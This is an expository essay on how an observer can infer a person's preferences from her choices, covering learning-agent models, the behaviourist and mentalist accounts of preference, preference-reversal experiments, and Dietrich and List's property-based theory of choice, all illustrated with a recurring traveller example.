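The standard models also assume that the agent already knows what she likes. But someone new to a city may experiment with the train, the plane and the coach before settling on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about such a learner from her actions alone, without seeing the reward she experiences from each one.

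In the first model, the learner has no regret in the long run, which means that her average loss per trip, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her best option by assuming that it is whatever she did last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this assumption loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

But the observer cannot recover the rest of her ranking. Suppose Ana takes the train every time. Her rewards might be 1 for the train and 0 for everything else, or she might like all the options equally, and she has no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any method of estimating rewards from such a learner will, in some case, have a total error that grows in proportion to the number of trips. The ambiguity becomes harmful as soon as her best option disappears. If the railway closed,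 the observer could not tell whether she would rather fly or take the coach.

In their second model, the learner chooses by the logit formula from her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth. She keeps taking worse options now and then, so the observer can infer how she ranks the options by counting how often she takes each one. If Ana took the train on 90 of 100 trips, the plane on 8 and the coach on 2, then with the noise parameter at 1 the observer estimates that the train's reward exceeds the plane's by $\log(90/8) \approx 2.4$, and the plane's exceeds the coach's by $\log(8/2) \approx 1.4$. Her early experiments distort these figures, but their influence fades. If her estimates improve fast enough, the observer's total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of trips, so the average error per trip shrinks.

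This closes the gap for people who are learning, provided they learn in the assumed way and the observer knows the noise parameter. The guarantee is weak for options the learner rarely takes, because a few more or fewer trips then change the estimate greatly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also admit that their second model does not capture the limits of human reasoning, since a learner who follows it exactly in the long run must come to know the value of every option. A film service that counted a new user's choices this way would gradually learn which genres she likes, but only if she kept watching some films she likes less.

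## Three views of what a preference is

The methods described so far mostly assume that Ana has preferences. Whether she does depends on what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that it is only a pattern in her choices. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes her choices. Defenders of the practical-reasoning account hold that it is usually a conclusion she reaches by weighing reasons, so she may have no preference until she has weighed them.

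The three views disagree about how an observer could be mistaken about someone's preferences. If an observer knows what Ana would choose from every possible menu, a behaviourist would say the observer has all the facts about her preferences. A mentalist would say the observer could still have her ranking backwards, because Ana may have false beliefs about what is on the menus. And if preferences come from deliberation, some of her choices may reflect a ranking she did not have until she was offered the menu.

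### A pattern in choices

The behaviourist view goes back to Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference by choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he may later have changed his mind.

The most combative modern version is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

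- Only evidence about choices should count for or against an economic theory.
- A theory's content is what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
- A theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some quantity.

The best argument for this position is that economists can predict choices and leave the study of motives to others. Suppose an economist wants to forecast how a tax on flights would change train travel. The theory that travellers love trains and the theory that they feel guilty about flying predict the same ticket sales at every price, so the economist can make the forecast without deciding between them. Anyone can check the forecast against ticket sales, while claims about guilt are harder to check.

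*Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (Yasgur 2011) sets out an early objection by Amartya Sen. The weak axiom forbids Ana to take the train over the plane one day and the plane over the train the next, but these two bits of behaviour do not contradict each other. The demand for consistency makes sense if she has a lasting attitude to trains and planes that both choices ought to express, but Samuelson wanted to do without such attitudes. A behaviourist can fairly answer that the axiom is a hypothesis about how people in fact choose. On that reading, though, if Ana violated the axiom, this would show only that the hypothesis does not fit her, not that she is irrational.

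Another objection is that preferences defined this way cannot explain anything. If Ana's preference for trains just is her habit of taking them, "she prefers trains" doesn't explain why she took one. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, objects that every explanation of a choice would then be trivial. Kate Vredenburgh has replied that some explanations work by unification rather than by citing causes, showing that many separate facts fit one simple pattern. A single preference ordering that covers Ana's trips, shopping and hotel choices would explain them in this way, even though it caused none of them.

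Other recent defenders appeal to the purposes of economics. Christopher Clarke argues that whether to treat preferences as real psychological variables depends on what the economist is trying to find out. Johanna Thoma and Vredenburgh argue that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box, leaving their workings unspecified. For example, a model of fares need not distinguish a traveller who takes the train out of habit from one who takes it after an hour of calculation. The philosopher Don Ross goes further, holding that patterns in choice are real, not just convenient, if we could not explain or predict behaviour as well without them.

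These replies justify a method better than a definition. They show that economists can often leave out psychology, but preferences may still involve it. The replies also depend on the patterns continuing, and the forecast of ticket sales may fail once clean planes arrive.

### A ranking in the mind

For Hausman, a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation, which means it covers everything that bears on the agent's choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. In everyday speech, someone might say she prefers the plane but feels obliged to take the train. Hausman would count the obligation as part of what determines her preference and say that, overall, she prefers the train.

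His main argument against behaviourism is that preferences and beliefs jointly produce choices, so the same choice can fit opposite preferences if the beliefs differ too. In his best-known illustration, Romeo would rather live with Juliet but kills himself because he falsely believes that she is dead. We can't infer from the act alone that he preferred death to a life with her.

The argument does not need a belief as extreme as Romeo's. Suppose Ana thinks that her flight will run with probability $p$, and that if the airline cancels it she will be stranded overnight. Give the train journey a utility of 0, a completed flight a utility of $u$ and a night in the airport a utility of −4. If she maximizes expected utility, taking the train shows that

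$$p\,u - 4(1-p) \le 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le \frac{4(1-p)}{p}.$$

| Ana's confidence that the flight will run | What her taking the train shows about $u$ |
|---|---|
| 99% | At most 0.04 |
| 80% | At most 1 |
| 50% | At most 4 |

If she is almost sure the flight will run, she can like flying only slightly more than the train, if at all. But if she thinks it is as likely as not to be cancelled, she may like flying much more. An observer who does not know $p$ learns almost nothing about $u$, and watching her make more trips does not help if her confidence stays the same.

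Thoma replies that the observer should describe the options as Ana sees them. At $p = 0.5$ her choice revealed a preference between a train journey and an even chance of being stranded, not between a train journey and a flight. Romeo likewise chose death over a life without Juliet. Thoma grants that this brings in some psychology, since the observer must know the agent's beliefs to describe her options. But it brings in only beliefs, and the preference itself can remain a pattern of choice.

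This is a good reply, and it narrows the dispute, because both sides now agree that a bare record of trains taken and flights available is not enough to infer a preference. It is less satisfying as a defence of Samuelson's programme, which was attractive because it let observers do without mental states altogether. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) presents the argument from belief as one of the two standard objections to the theory, along with the argument that preferences must be able to cause choices. Beck rejects the recent attempts to revive the theory.

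Hausman also argues that people have preferences between outcomes they never get to choose between. Suppose Ana decides whether to visit a friend on Friday or Saturday, and the friend then decides whether they go to a concert or a football match. To choose a day sensibly, Ana has to consider how much she would enjoy each event on each day, although she will never choose between the events. All of game theory relies on such rankings. Hausman (2000) concludes in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists misread a reasonable demand for testable theories as a ban on mentioning mental states.

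A behaviourist could ask Ana which event she would pick and treat her answer as one more piece of behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests. But her answer, "the concert", is a choice of words, which she may make to please the questioner. To treat it as evidence that she would pick the concert, the behaviourist has to assume that she is sincerely reporting something.

#### Evidence for a ranking and the ranking itself

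Dietrich and List think behaviourists confuse the claim that choices are the only evidence economists may use with the claim that economic theories are only about choices. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. The phrase "revealed preference" itself suggests that a choice is evidence of something else. Dietrich and List also reject the restriction on evidence, because scientists regularly find ways to observe what they previously could not.

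Their positive argument has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic decisions contain relations that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories need are real.
3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. The second premise is the weak point. Some philosophers of science, such as Bas van Fraassen, hold that accepting a theory means believing only what it implies about observable things, and a behaviourist could say the same about economics. The conclusion is also more modest than it looks, because Dietrich and List need only assume that playing the right role, such as motivating action, is a sign of a mental state. Ross also identifies preferences by their role in producing behaviour, so his view is closer to theirs than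 the labels "behaviourist" and "mentalist" suggest.

A stronger reason to care about the difference is that several mental explanations can fit the same choices. In Sen's example, a dinner guest who likes big apples takes the medium one when the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple. When the host offers only the medium and the small, the guest takes the small one. No ordering of the apples by size explains both choices. The guest may be following a rule against taking the largest apple, may care about the host's good opinion, or may value each apple differently depending on what else is offered. Dietrich and List point out that these explanations predict different answers when the guest is asked about motives, and different choices in situations nobody has yet observed. For instance, if the host leaves the room, a guest who wants only to impress the host may take the big apple,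 but one who cares about the rule will not.

The economist Peter Wakker calls a model paramorphic if it gets the choices right by a process unlike the real one, and homeomorphic if it gets the process right too. A table listing which apple the guest takes from each bowl is paramorphic, and it can't predict what the guest would take from a bowl of pears.

#### How much a complete ranking demands

Erik Angner objects that Hausman's definition commits economists to a theory of how people form preferences. If Ana's ranking takes everything relevant into account, she must have weighed everything relevant for every pair of alternatives, and economists have never modelled this process.

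Hausman answers that nobody makes a complete ranking. Even an ordinary preference depends on many things. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop might drip on his suit. A ranking that holds in every context would have to cover complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops, and nobody has ranked all of those. Economists idealize, which works tolerably when someone is choosing from, say, a short list of cars. They typically leave the question of where preferences come from to other disciplines, though Hausman thinks they could sometimes say more.

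This answers Angner, but it leaves the work of forming a ranking outside Hausman's account of preference. Hausman agrees that the only plausible way to get anything like a complete and transitive ranking would be to settle many competing considerations first.

Michael Mandler argues that neither choices nor judgements about what is better can justify both completeness and transitivity. The usual argument for completeness, as Yasgur explains it, is that we can force anyone to choose. If Ana will have to walk unless she picks the train or the plane, she will pick one. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any exchange she considers an improvement. A dealer can trade her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less.

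The money pump works because the collector thinks that each exchange leaves her better off. Ana's forced choice expresses no such judgement, and she might not pay a cent to change her ticket. So forced choices are complete, but they need not be transitive. Sincere judgements should be transitive, but an agent may have no judgement about some pairs of options. An economist who relies on forced choice for completeness and the money pump for transitivity is therefore using "preference" in two senses. Someone may still have a complete and transitive ranking, but Mandler's dilemma means that an observer needs a further reason to attribute one to her. Yasgur looks for that reason in practical reasoning.

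### A conclusion of practical reasoning

In *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?* (2011), the Spanish translation of a chapter of *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle asks why there is no accepted logic of practical reasoning to match the logic of belief. He answers that practical reasoning mostly consists of settling conflicts between desires, and that this process produces the agent's ranking of preferences.

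A traveller wants to go to Paris and believes that flying is the best way to get there. It seems to follow that he wants to fly. But he also wants to avoid whatever makes him sick and frightened, and flying does both, so by the same reasoning he wants not to fly. His basic desires, to be in Paris and to avoid nausea, were consistent, and so were his beliefs, but reasoning correctly from them has led him to two conflicting desires. Searle thinks this is normal for a rational person. Even someone who feels well on planes does not want to pay for the ticket, stand in the queue or fight over the armrest.

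A utility theorist would reply that the traveller prefers an uncomfortable trip to Paris over a comfortable stay at home, and that this preference resolves the conflict. Searle accepts this as far as it goes, but objects to the idea that the traveller had the preference beforehand. He argues that people typically work out what they prefer by deciding how much the discomfort matters compared with the trip, so a rational agent need not have ranked all combinations of her desires before she starts to deliberate. He adds that writing "the best way, all things considered" into the premises only hides the difficulty, which is finding out what that way is.

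#### Direction of fit

Searle explains the difference between the two kinds of reasoning by direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world. If Ana believes that her train leaves at noon and it leaves at eleven, her belief is wrong. Desires work the other way round. If she wants the eleven o'clock train to leave at noon, there is nothing wrong with her desire, and she would like the timetable to change.

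A rational person therefore cannot knowingly believe both that the train leaves at noon and that it does not, because the world can match only one of these beliefs, but she can knowingly want both to leave and to stay. Beliefs also commit her to their consequences in a way that desires do not. A dentist who wants to drill a tooth, and believes that drilling will hurt, does not thereby want to hurt the patient. Searle points out that if the drilling turns out to be painless, one of the dentist's beliefs was false, but none of the dentist's desires has gone unsatisfied.

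Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires, but unlike desires, they can't rationally conflict. It is irrational for Ana to intend both to leave and to stay, because an intention is supposed to lead to action and she can't do both. She therefore has to settle the matter in moving from her desires to an intention, and Searle thinks this is where a preference usually appears.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, use direction of fit to explain why reasonable people disagree about what to do. With enough information, people should be able to agree about the past, since there is only one, but many futures are possible, and people with different values will try to bring about different ones. Their example is the US Supreme Court, which decided nearly a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four, although all nine judges had the same facts and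 precedents. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, take Searle to have shown that it is unrealistic to assume a value ordering at the outset, and they design dialogues in which an ordering emerges as the speakers defend their arguments.

Searle also denies that all reasons for action come from desires. In an example from the course notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, a man orders a beer, drinks it, and then finds that he has no desire to pay. He still has a reason to pay, which he created by ordering. *Rational action entails rational desire* disputes this part of Searle's theory and argues that a theory of rational action should centre on rational desires instead. If Searle is right, an observer trying to reconstruct someone's ranking could have a full list of her desires and still miss some of what she weighs.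 But the claim that preferences come from deliberation does not depend on this dispute, because the traveller's conflict over Paris involved only desires.

Searle admits that he cannot prove that every set of desires leads to conflicts, and relies on the ease of finding examples. The word "typically" also allows for preferences that need no deliberation, such as a taste for chocolate over vanilla. The most serious objection is that deliberation may uncover a ranking that already existed, much as doing a sum reveals an answer that was already fixed. Introspection will not settle this, because discovering a preference and forming one can feel the same. But experimenters can look for evidence by asking about the same options in two ways, as in the study of the polluted beach.

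### Preferences that reverse with the question

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic experiment in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In each pair, the safe bet had a high chance of a small prize and the long shot had a low chance of a large one. In one pair, which later experimenters also used, the safe bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. On average, the safe bet pays $3.86 and the long shot $3.85.

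The subjects first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one if they owned it. Of 173 subjects, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

This is a cycle of the sort that the consistency tests forbid. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet, but would sell it for $3.50 and the long shot only for $5. If the price shows what a bet is worth to her, then

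$$\text{safe bet} \succ \text{long shot} \sim 5 \text{ dollars} \succ 3.50 \text{ dollars} \sim \text{safe bet}.$$

In 1979 two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to show that the result was irrelevant to economics. They suspected, among other things, that subjects playing for imaginary money had not bothered to think. In their own experiments, subjects who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time when the money was imaginary and 70% of the time when it was real. With real money, subjects who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safe bet only 13% of the time. Ordinary carelessness would not produce one kind of reversal so much more often than the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found the effect among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

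In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman reported that only about a tenth of the reversals reflected preferences that were circular, while about two thirds came from subjects pricing the long shot too high. The likely reason is that people focus more on the amount they could win when naming a price in dollars, and more on their chances of winning when choosing.

Preference reversals soon became rare when experimenters repeatedly traded with inconsistent subjects and took their money, as the dealer did with the stamp collector. Some experiments in which subjects set prices in repeated auctions had the same result. Plott concluded that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them.

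Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw the opposite conclusion from the research that Lichtenstein and Slovic began, namely that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. The experiments do not quite settle which conclusion is right. Tversky and his colleagues' results are compatible with a stable ranking that prices measure badly. A subject who stops reversing after losing money may have discovered what she always preferred, or may have learned to keep her answers consistent. The experiments do rule out the simple view that any sensible question elicits the same ranking. Most choices that interest observers also involve no repeated trading, so nobody profits from Ana, for example, each time her view of the train differs from what she would pay for a ticket.

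### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-step model of how an agent gets from her values to a choice. First she evaluates the options separately against each value that matters to her. Then she commensurates, combining these evaluations into a single ranking as far as she can. Finally she decides, using that ranking, which may still have gaps, to choose an action.

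Suppose Ana cares about time and emissions, and has evaluated three ways of getting to the city:

| | Journey time | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 4 hours | 150 kg |
| Train | 6 hours | 10 kg |
| Coach | 9 hours | 25 kg |

There are many ways to combine these figures into a single ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention ranking one value strictly above another, and keeping one value within limits while doing as well as possible on the rest. Suppose Ana uses the second method. On an ordinary trip she takes the cleanest option that gets her there within seven hours, so her ranking is train, plane, coach. On holiday she sets no time limit, and her ranking becomes train, coach, plane. Before an urgent meeting she allows only five hours and has to fly.

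An observer who knew only her choices would see her preference between plane and coach reverse from one trip to the next. According to the model, her values and evaluations have not changed, but she has combined them differently because the occasion was different. The observer could treat "coach on holiday" and "coach on an ordinary trip" as separate outcomes, as with the diner's steak, but would need to know about the deadline to see why that distinction matters and the colour of the coach does not.

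Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that people go through all three stages every time. A regular commuter may have stored the result and act from habit, though we can still understand the habit through the values behind it. They offer the model as a productive way to describe decisions, but it makes values harder to infer because it explains each choice by at least three things, any of which could have been different. If Ana takes the coach, she may care about the climate, or have plenty of time, or have decided carelessly. The previous section showed that a reward is hard to separate from a decision rule, and this model adds another unknown between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal enough about people's values.

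### What a utility function can represent afterwards

A utility theorist can accept everything in the last three parts, because utility is only a way of recording preferences and was never meant to explain where they come from. If Ana's ranking is complete and transitive, a utility function can represent it, however she reached it. On an ordinary trip she ranks train above plane above coach, so a utility function can assign them 3, 2 and 1. For infinitely many alternatives, Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that a complete and transitive ranking has a continuous utility function if it meets some technical conditions.

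The reply is correct, and it refutes a careless version of the practical-reasoning view on which deliberation cannot be described mathematically. But an unrestricted utility function can fit any behaviour, as the degenerate rewards in the previous section did, so we learn little about an agent from the fact that one exists. The reply also holds only once the agent's ranking is complete and transitive, and only if the list of options stays the same.

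#### New options

A railway company introduces a night train that takes 12 hours and emits 8 kg. Ana's utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the existing options don't determine where it ranks. Ignoring ties, it could go in any of four places, since a utility of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 or 0.5 would be equally consistent with her existing ranking. An observer who knows how she made that ranking can infer more. The night train exceeds the seven-hour limit, so it ranks below the train and the plane on an ordinary trip, but it ranks first on holiday.

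The utility theorist can respond by defining utility over journey times and emissions instead of over the names of the options. For example, utility could be the negative of the emissions in kilograms, minus another 1,000 if the journey lasts more than seven hours. The train scores −10, the plane −150, the night train −1,008 and the coach −1,025. This function reproduces Ana's ranking and extends it to any option with a known time and emissions.

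That is a real success for the utility representation, which is also compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that a bare list of comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance in new situations. But the theorist learned to use time and emissions, and to put the limit at seven hours, from Ana's reasons and not from her ranking of the three options. The function predicts her choice because it now summarizes how she deliberates.

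Some values are hard to represent even this way. Judging whether an action was helpful, unlike measuring its duration, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made that easier. A modeller can add a "helpfulness" column to the table, but filling it in takes the kind of judgement that the column was meant to replace.

#### Incomparable values

Sometimes deliberation ends without a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Even after careful thought, this person may be unable to say that either option is better or that the two are equally good. The representation theorem does not apply here, because it assumes completeness.

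One way to represent incomplete preferences is to use several utility functions and count an option as better only if all of them agree. If Ana has one function for time and another for emissions, and no way to trade them off, she prefers the train to the coach because it does better on both. The plane is faster than the train but has higher emissions, so those two stay unranked. This approach keeps the mathematics of utility functions and shows where her ranking is incomplete, but it abandons the claim that a single number measures how good each option is for her.

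The theorist might insist that Ana will eventually choose something, and that her choice will show which option has the higher number. This is the forced choice from Mandler's dilemma. It produces a complete record of what she does, but the record includes choices she made only because she had to. An assistant that treats those choices as judgements will conclude that she prefers the plane merely because she took it.

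#### Changes of mind

A utility function describes a ranking at one time. If Ana reconsiders and changes her ranking, the theorist can supply a second function, but the two functions do not explain how she got from one ranking to the other.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a way to model one kind of change. Give each complete possibility a fixed utility, and let the value of an option be the average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that her train runs on clean electricity. A clean train has a utility of 10 for her, a diesel train 2 and the plane 6. She values the train at

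$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2,$$

and takes it. Then she learns that the line uses diesel. The train's value drops to 2 and she flies. Her preference between train and plane has reversed, while the utilities of the three possibilities have stayed exactly as they were.

Jeffrey's model therefore handles changes of mind that come from new information but not those that come from new values, because it holds the utilities of the possibilities fixed. If Ana had instead stopped caring about emissions, the 10 and the 2 would have to change, and the model has no rule for when or how. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several reasons to think such changes are real: habit and imitation alter what people like, tastes shift with age, and the idea of refining one's taste makes little sense if only beliefs can change.

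Someone watching the station can't tell the two changes apart, because Ana stops taking the train in both cases. Suppose the railway then electrifies the line. If she switched because the train was diesel, she should come back once she hears the news, but if she no longer cares about emissions, the news gives her no reason to.

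## Explaining choices by the properties an agent cares about

When Ana stops caring about emissions, she may start to prefer the plane. Jeffrey's model cannot explain this change, but part of her outlook may have stayed the same. In Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), an agent ranks combinations of properties, and her preferences change when different properties start to motivate her. Suppose the train is low-emission, the plane is fast, and Ana ranks the combinations like this:

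$$\{\text{low-emission, fast}\} > \{\text{low-emission}\} > \{\text{fast}\} > \varnothing.$$

When both properties motivate her, she compares {low-emission} with {fast} and takes the train. Once emissions no longer motivate her, the train has no property she cares about, so she compares the empty combination, $\varnothing$, with {fast} and flies. Her preference between the train and the plane has reversed, but her ranking of combinations is unchanged.

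Dietrich and List give the similar example of someone who used to choose food for its rich taste but, after suffering from gallstones, considers only whether it is healthy. The theory doesn't explain how the ranking itself changes, as it would if Ana still cared about both properties but came to put speed first.

### Salience and the underlying ranking

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, use this idea to explain observed choices. An agent chooses in a context $K$, which consists of a menu of options and, if necessary, other circumstances such as background music. A property is anything that can be true of an option in a context. There are three kinds:

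- An option property depends only on the option, such as a yoghurt's being low-fat.
- A context property depends only on the context, such as whether the shop stocks premium brands.
- A relational property depends on both, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf.

The modeller begins with a list of properties that might matter to the agent, and then describes the agent in two parts. The salience function $M$ gives, for each context $K$, the set $M(K)$ of properties that motivate her there. The underlying ranking orders sets of properties, called bundles. If $P(x,K)$ is the set of listed properties that option $x$ has in context $K$, the agent perceives $x$ as the bundle

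$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K),$$

and chooses an option whose perceived bundle ranks at least as high as any other on the menu.

The one restriction is that the same properties must motivate the agent in any two contexts with the same context properties. Otherwise a modeller could explain any odd choice by supposing that the agent cared about something else on that occasion.

The modeller doesn't know which properties the agent perceives before seeing some of her choices, and so can't start by defining each option as the bundle of those properties. Her perception of an option can also change with the menu. For example, the same slice of cake may be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another.

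### Four guests and a fruit basket

Dietrich and List adapt Sen's example of the polite guest, who never takes the largest piece on offer. In their version, a polite guest avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. The basket may hold apples, bananas and chocolate-covered pears, each of which can be big, medium or small. The list of properties contains the three sizes, "polite" (not the last of its kind) and "chocolate-offering" (the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit). There are four guests:

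- Bonnie takes the largest fruit available.
- Pauline takes the largest fruit that is not the last of its kind. If every fruit is the last of its kind, she takes the largest.
- Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets, unless there is chocolate in the basket. The smell makes him hungry, and he takes the largest.
- William behaves like Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then behaves like Bonnie.

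Their choices from three baskets show the differences:

| | A: two small apples, one big banana | B: one small apple, one big banana | C: basket A plus two small chocolate-covered pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Banana | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Apple | Banana | Apple or pear |
| Coco | Any | Either | Banana |
| William | Apple | Banana | Banana |

Suppose basket B is what remains of basket A after someone else has taken an apple. Pauline would have taken an apple over the banana from A, but she takes the banana over the remaining apple from B. This violates the weak axiom, and no ranking of the fruits themselves can explain both choices. A ranking of bundles can:

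$$\{\text{big, polite}\} > \{\text{medium, polite}\} > \{\text{small, polite}\} > \{\text{big}\} > \{\text{medium}\} > \{\text{small}\}.$$

In basket A, each apple is {small, polite} and the banana is {big}, so Pauline chooses an apple. In basket B, taking the only apple would be impolite, so the apple is just {small} and she chooses the banana. These choices violate the weak axiom, even though the same properties motivate her both times and she ranks them in the same way.

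The other guests need different models. Bonnie cares only about size. No property motivates Coco when there is no chocolate, so he perceives every fruit as the same empty bundle. William has the same ranking as Pauline, but politeness stops motivating him when he smells chocolate, so he perceives the apples in basket C as {small} and the banana as {big}.

Dietrich and List call Pauline's motivation context-related, because she cares about how an option relates to the rest of the menu. They call Coco's context-variant, because different properties motivate him in different contexts. William's motivation is both context-related and context-variant, while Bonnie's is neither.

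They suggest that context-variant motivation often explains failures of rationality, such as choosing differently when someone rewords the options, while context-related motivation often explains more sophisticated behaviour, such as following a norm. Their example of the latter is a professor who votes for a reform if the dean followed the proper procedures and against it otherwise. The distinction is useful because Pauline's good manners and William's weak will count as the same kind of failure under the weak axiom. They acknowledge that it is only a rough guide. Ana might care about legroom only on long journeys, which is context-variant but reasonable.

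### Which choices the theory can explain

A theory that could explain any choices would predict nothing. Dietrich and List prove that, for a given list of properties, a model of this kind fits an agent's choices exactly when two conditions hold. To allow for ties, they count an option as chosen if the agent would be willing to take it.

1. If two options on a menu have the same listed properties, the agent chooses both or neither.
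2. Say that bundle $S$ is revealed at least as good as bundle $T$ if, in some context, the agent chose an option with bundle $S$ when one with bundle $T$ was available. If a bundle on a menu is revealed at least as good as every bundle on that menu, the agent chooses an option that has it.

The second condition adapts one of Richter's conditions so that it applies to bundles of properties instead of options. A bundle here contains all the listed properties an option has, including context properties, so choices from baskets with chocolate place no limits on choices from baskets without it.

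Suppose a guest takes a small apple from basket A, but the big apple from a basket of two small bananas and one big apple. Both baskets offer the bundles {small, polite} and {big}, and she chooses a different bundle each time. This violates the second condition, so no model using the current list of properties can explain her choices. If the modeller adds "apple" to the list, a preference for apples explains both choices.

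That addition is sensible, but if the list contained a separate property for being each particular option in each particular context, a model would fit any choices. Its explanation for the guest taking the apple from that basket would be that it was the apple in that basket. Dietrich and List compare this to answering "I preferred it" when someone asks why you became a teacher instead of a banker.

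They reply that standard choice theory has the same weakness. If a modeller describes every option as "this fruit from this basket", no option appears on two menus, so no choices can conflict. All sciences rely on such background assumptions. When Mercury strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier defended the theory by supposing that there was another planet, Vulcan. The reply is fair, and an explicit list of properties at least lets critics see what the modeller has assumed. But the less plausible the list is, the less we learn when the model fits the agent's choices.

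### Fixed and shifting motivation

Surprisingly, every model in which motivation shifts has a behavioural equivalent in which it is fixed. In the fixed model of Coco, the three sizes and "chocolate-offering" motivate him in every context. He ranks all sizes equally without chocolate, and ranks bigger fruit higher with it:

$$\{\text{big}\} \equiv \{\text{medium}\} \equiv \{\text{small}\},$$

$$\{\text{big, chocolate}\} > \{\text{medium, chocolate}\} > \{\text{small, chocolate}\}.$$

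Here "chocolate" is short for "chocolate-offering". This model produces the same choices as the one in which the smell of chocolate makes him start to care about size.

The general proof works in the same way. In the new model, every listed property motivates the agent in every context. The context properties in two options' bundles identify which properties would have motivated her in the original model, and the new ranking compares the options by applying the original ranking to those properties alone. The new ranking therefore accounts for the effects of context that the salience function explained before. As with rewards and decision rules, we cannot tell from choices alone which part of the model is responsible for a change in behaviour.

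The same uncertainty affects the attraction effect, a well-known finding in consumer research. Suppose Ana is torn between a cheap train and a fast plane, and the booking site adds a second train that is slower and more expensive than the first. People then become more likely to choose the first train, which is clearly better than the second. Dietrich and List offer two explanations. Ana may always care how many other options an option beats outright. Or the second train may make her notice that the first is better than it, which was already true but had not mattered to her.

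### Finding out which properties motivate

When several models fit an agent's choices, an observer can try to count a property as motivating only if it makes an observable difference to those choices. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, turn this into a test. If a shopper picks a large blue T-shirt over a small red one, the reason could be its size or its colour, so the observer should compare options that differ as little as possible. Suppose Pauline takes an apple from a basket of two big apples and one big banana. Both kinds of fruit are big, but only the apple is a polite choice, so politeness must have motivated her.

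A property can matter to an agent even when the options on each menu never differ in it. Suppose a shop sells only large T-shirts on some days and only small ones on others. A shopper takes the darkest shirt when the shirts are large and the lightest when they are small. If nothing else about those days could explain why her choice reverses, the test counts size as motivating.

The test also compares only contexts with the same context properties. Someone who buys moisturiser instead of sunscreen on a cloudy day may still care about UV protection when it is sunny.

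An observer who knows which properties motivate the agent can infer from her choices how she ranks bundles of those properties. If she chose an option that she perceived as having one bundle when she could have chosen an option that she perceived as having another, she ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. With enough kinds of fruit, this procedure recovers the original models of all four guests.

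The approach works less well when two properties never vary independently. In another example, a voter supports experienced candidates in one election and young ones in the next, and every candidate is either experienced or young, but not both. An obvious explanation is that experience motivated him the first time and youth the second. But he could equally have voted for experienced candidates because he disliked youth. His choices can't distinguish these motives, so the test counts both properties as motivating in both elections. He then perceives the same two bundles each time, {experienced} and {young}, but chooses differently. No ranking of those bundles fits his votes, although the obvious explanation does.

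Ana's two trips raise the same problem. Her train and plane differ in speed, comfort and emissions, and the observer has seen no choices between options that differ in only one or two of these. The test therefore counts all three as motivating, although it was meant to attribute as few motives as possible. In their 2016 article, Dietrich and List restrict a simpler version of the test to data varied enough to show what the agent chooses when any property is removed from the options. Ana's data would have to include a choice between a train and a plane that differ only in their emissions, which she may never face.

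The observer could also ask the agent. Dietrich and List accept verbal reports as evidence, as well as physiological responses to particular properties. They hypothesise that people may know better what they are considering than what made them consider it. Coco can probably say that he took the banana because it was big, but he may not realise that the smell of chocolate made him care about its size. If so, reports are better evidence of what motivates someone in a given context than of why their motivation changes between contexts. Some people also have reasons not to be frank, as William might if his host asked why he took the last banana.

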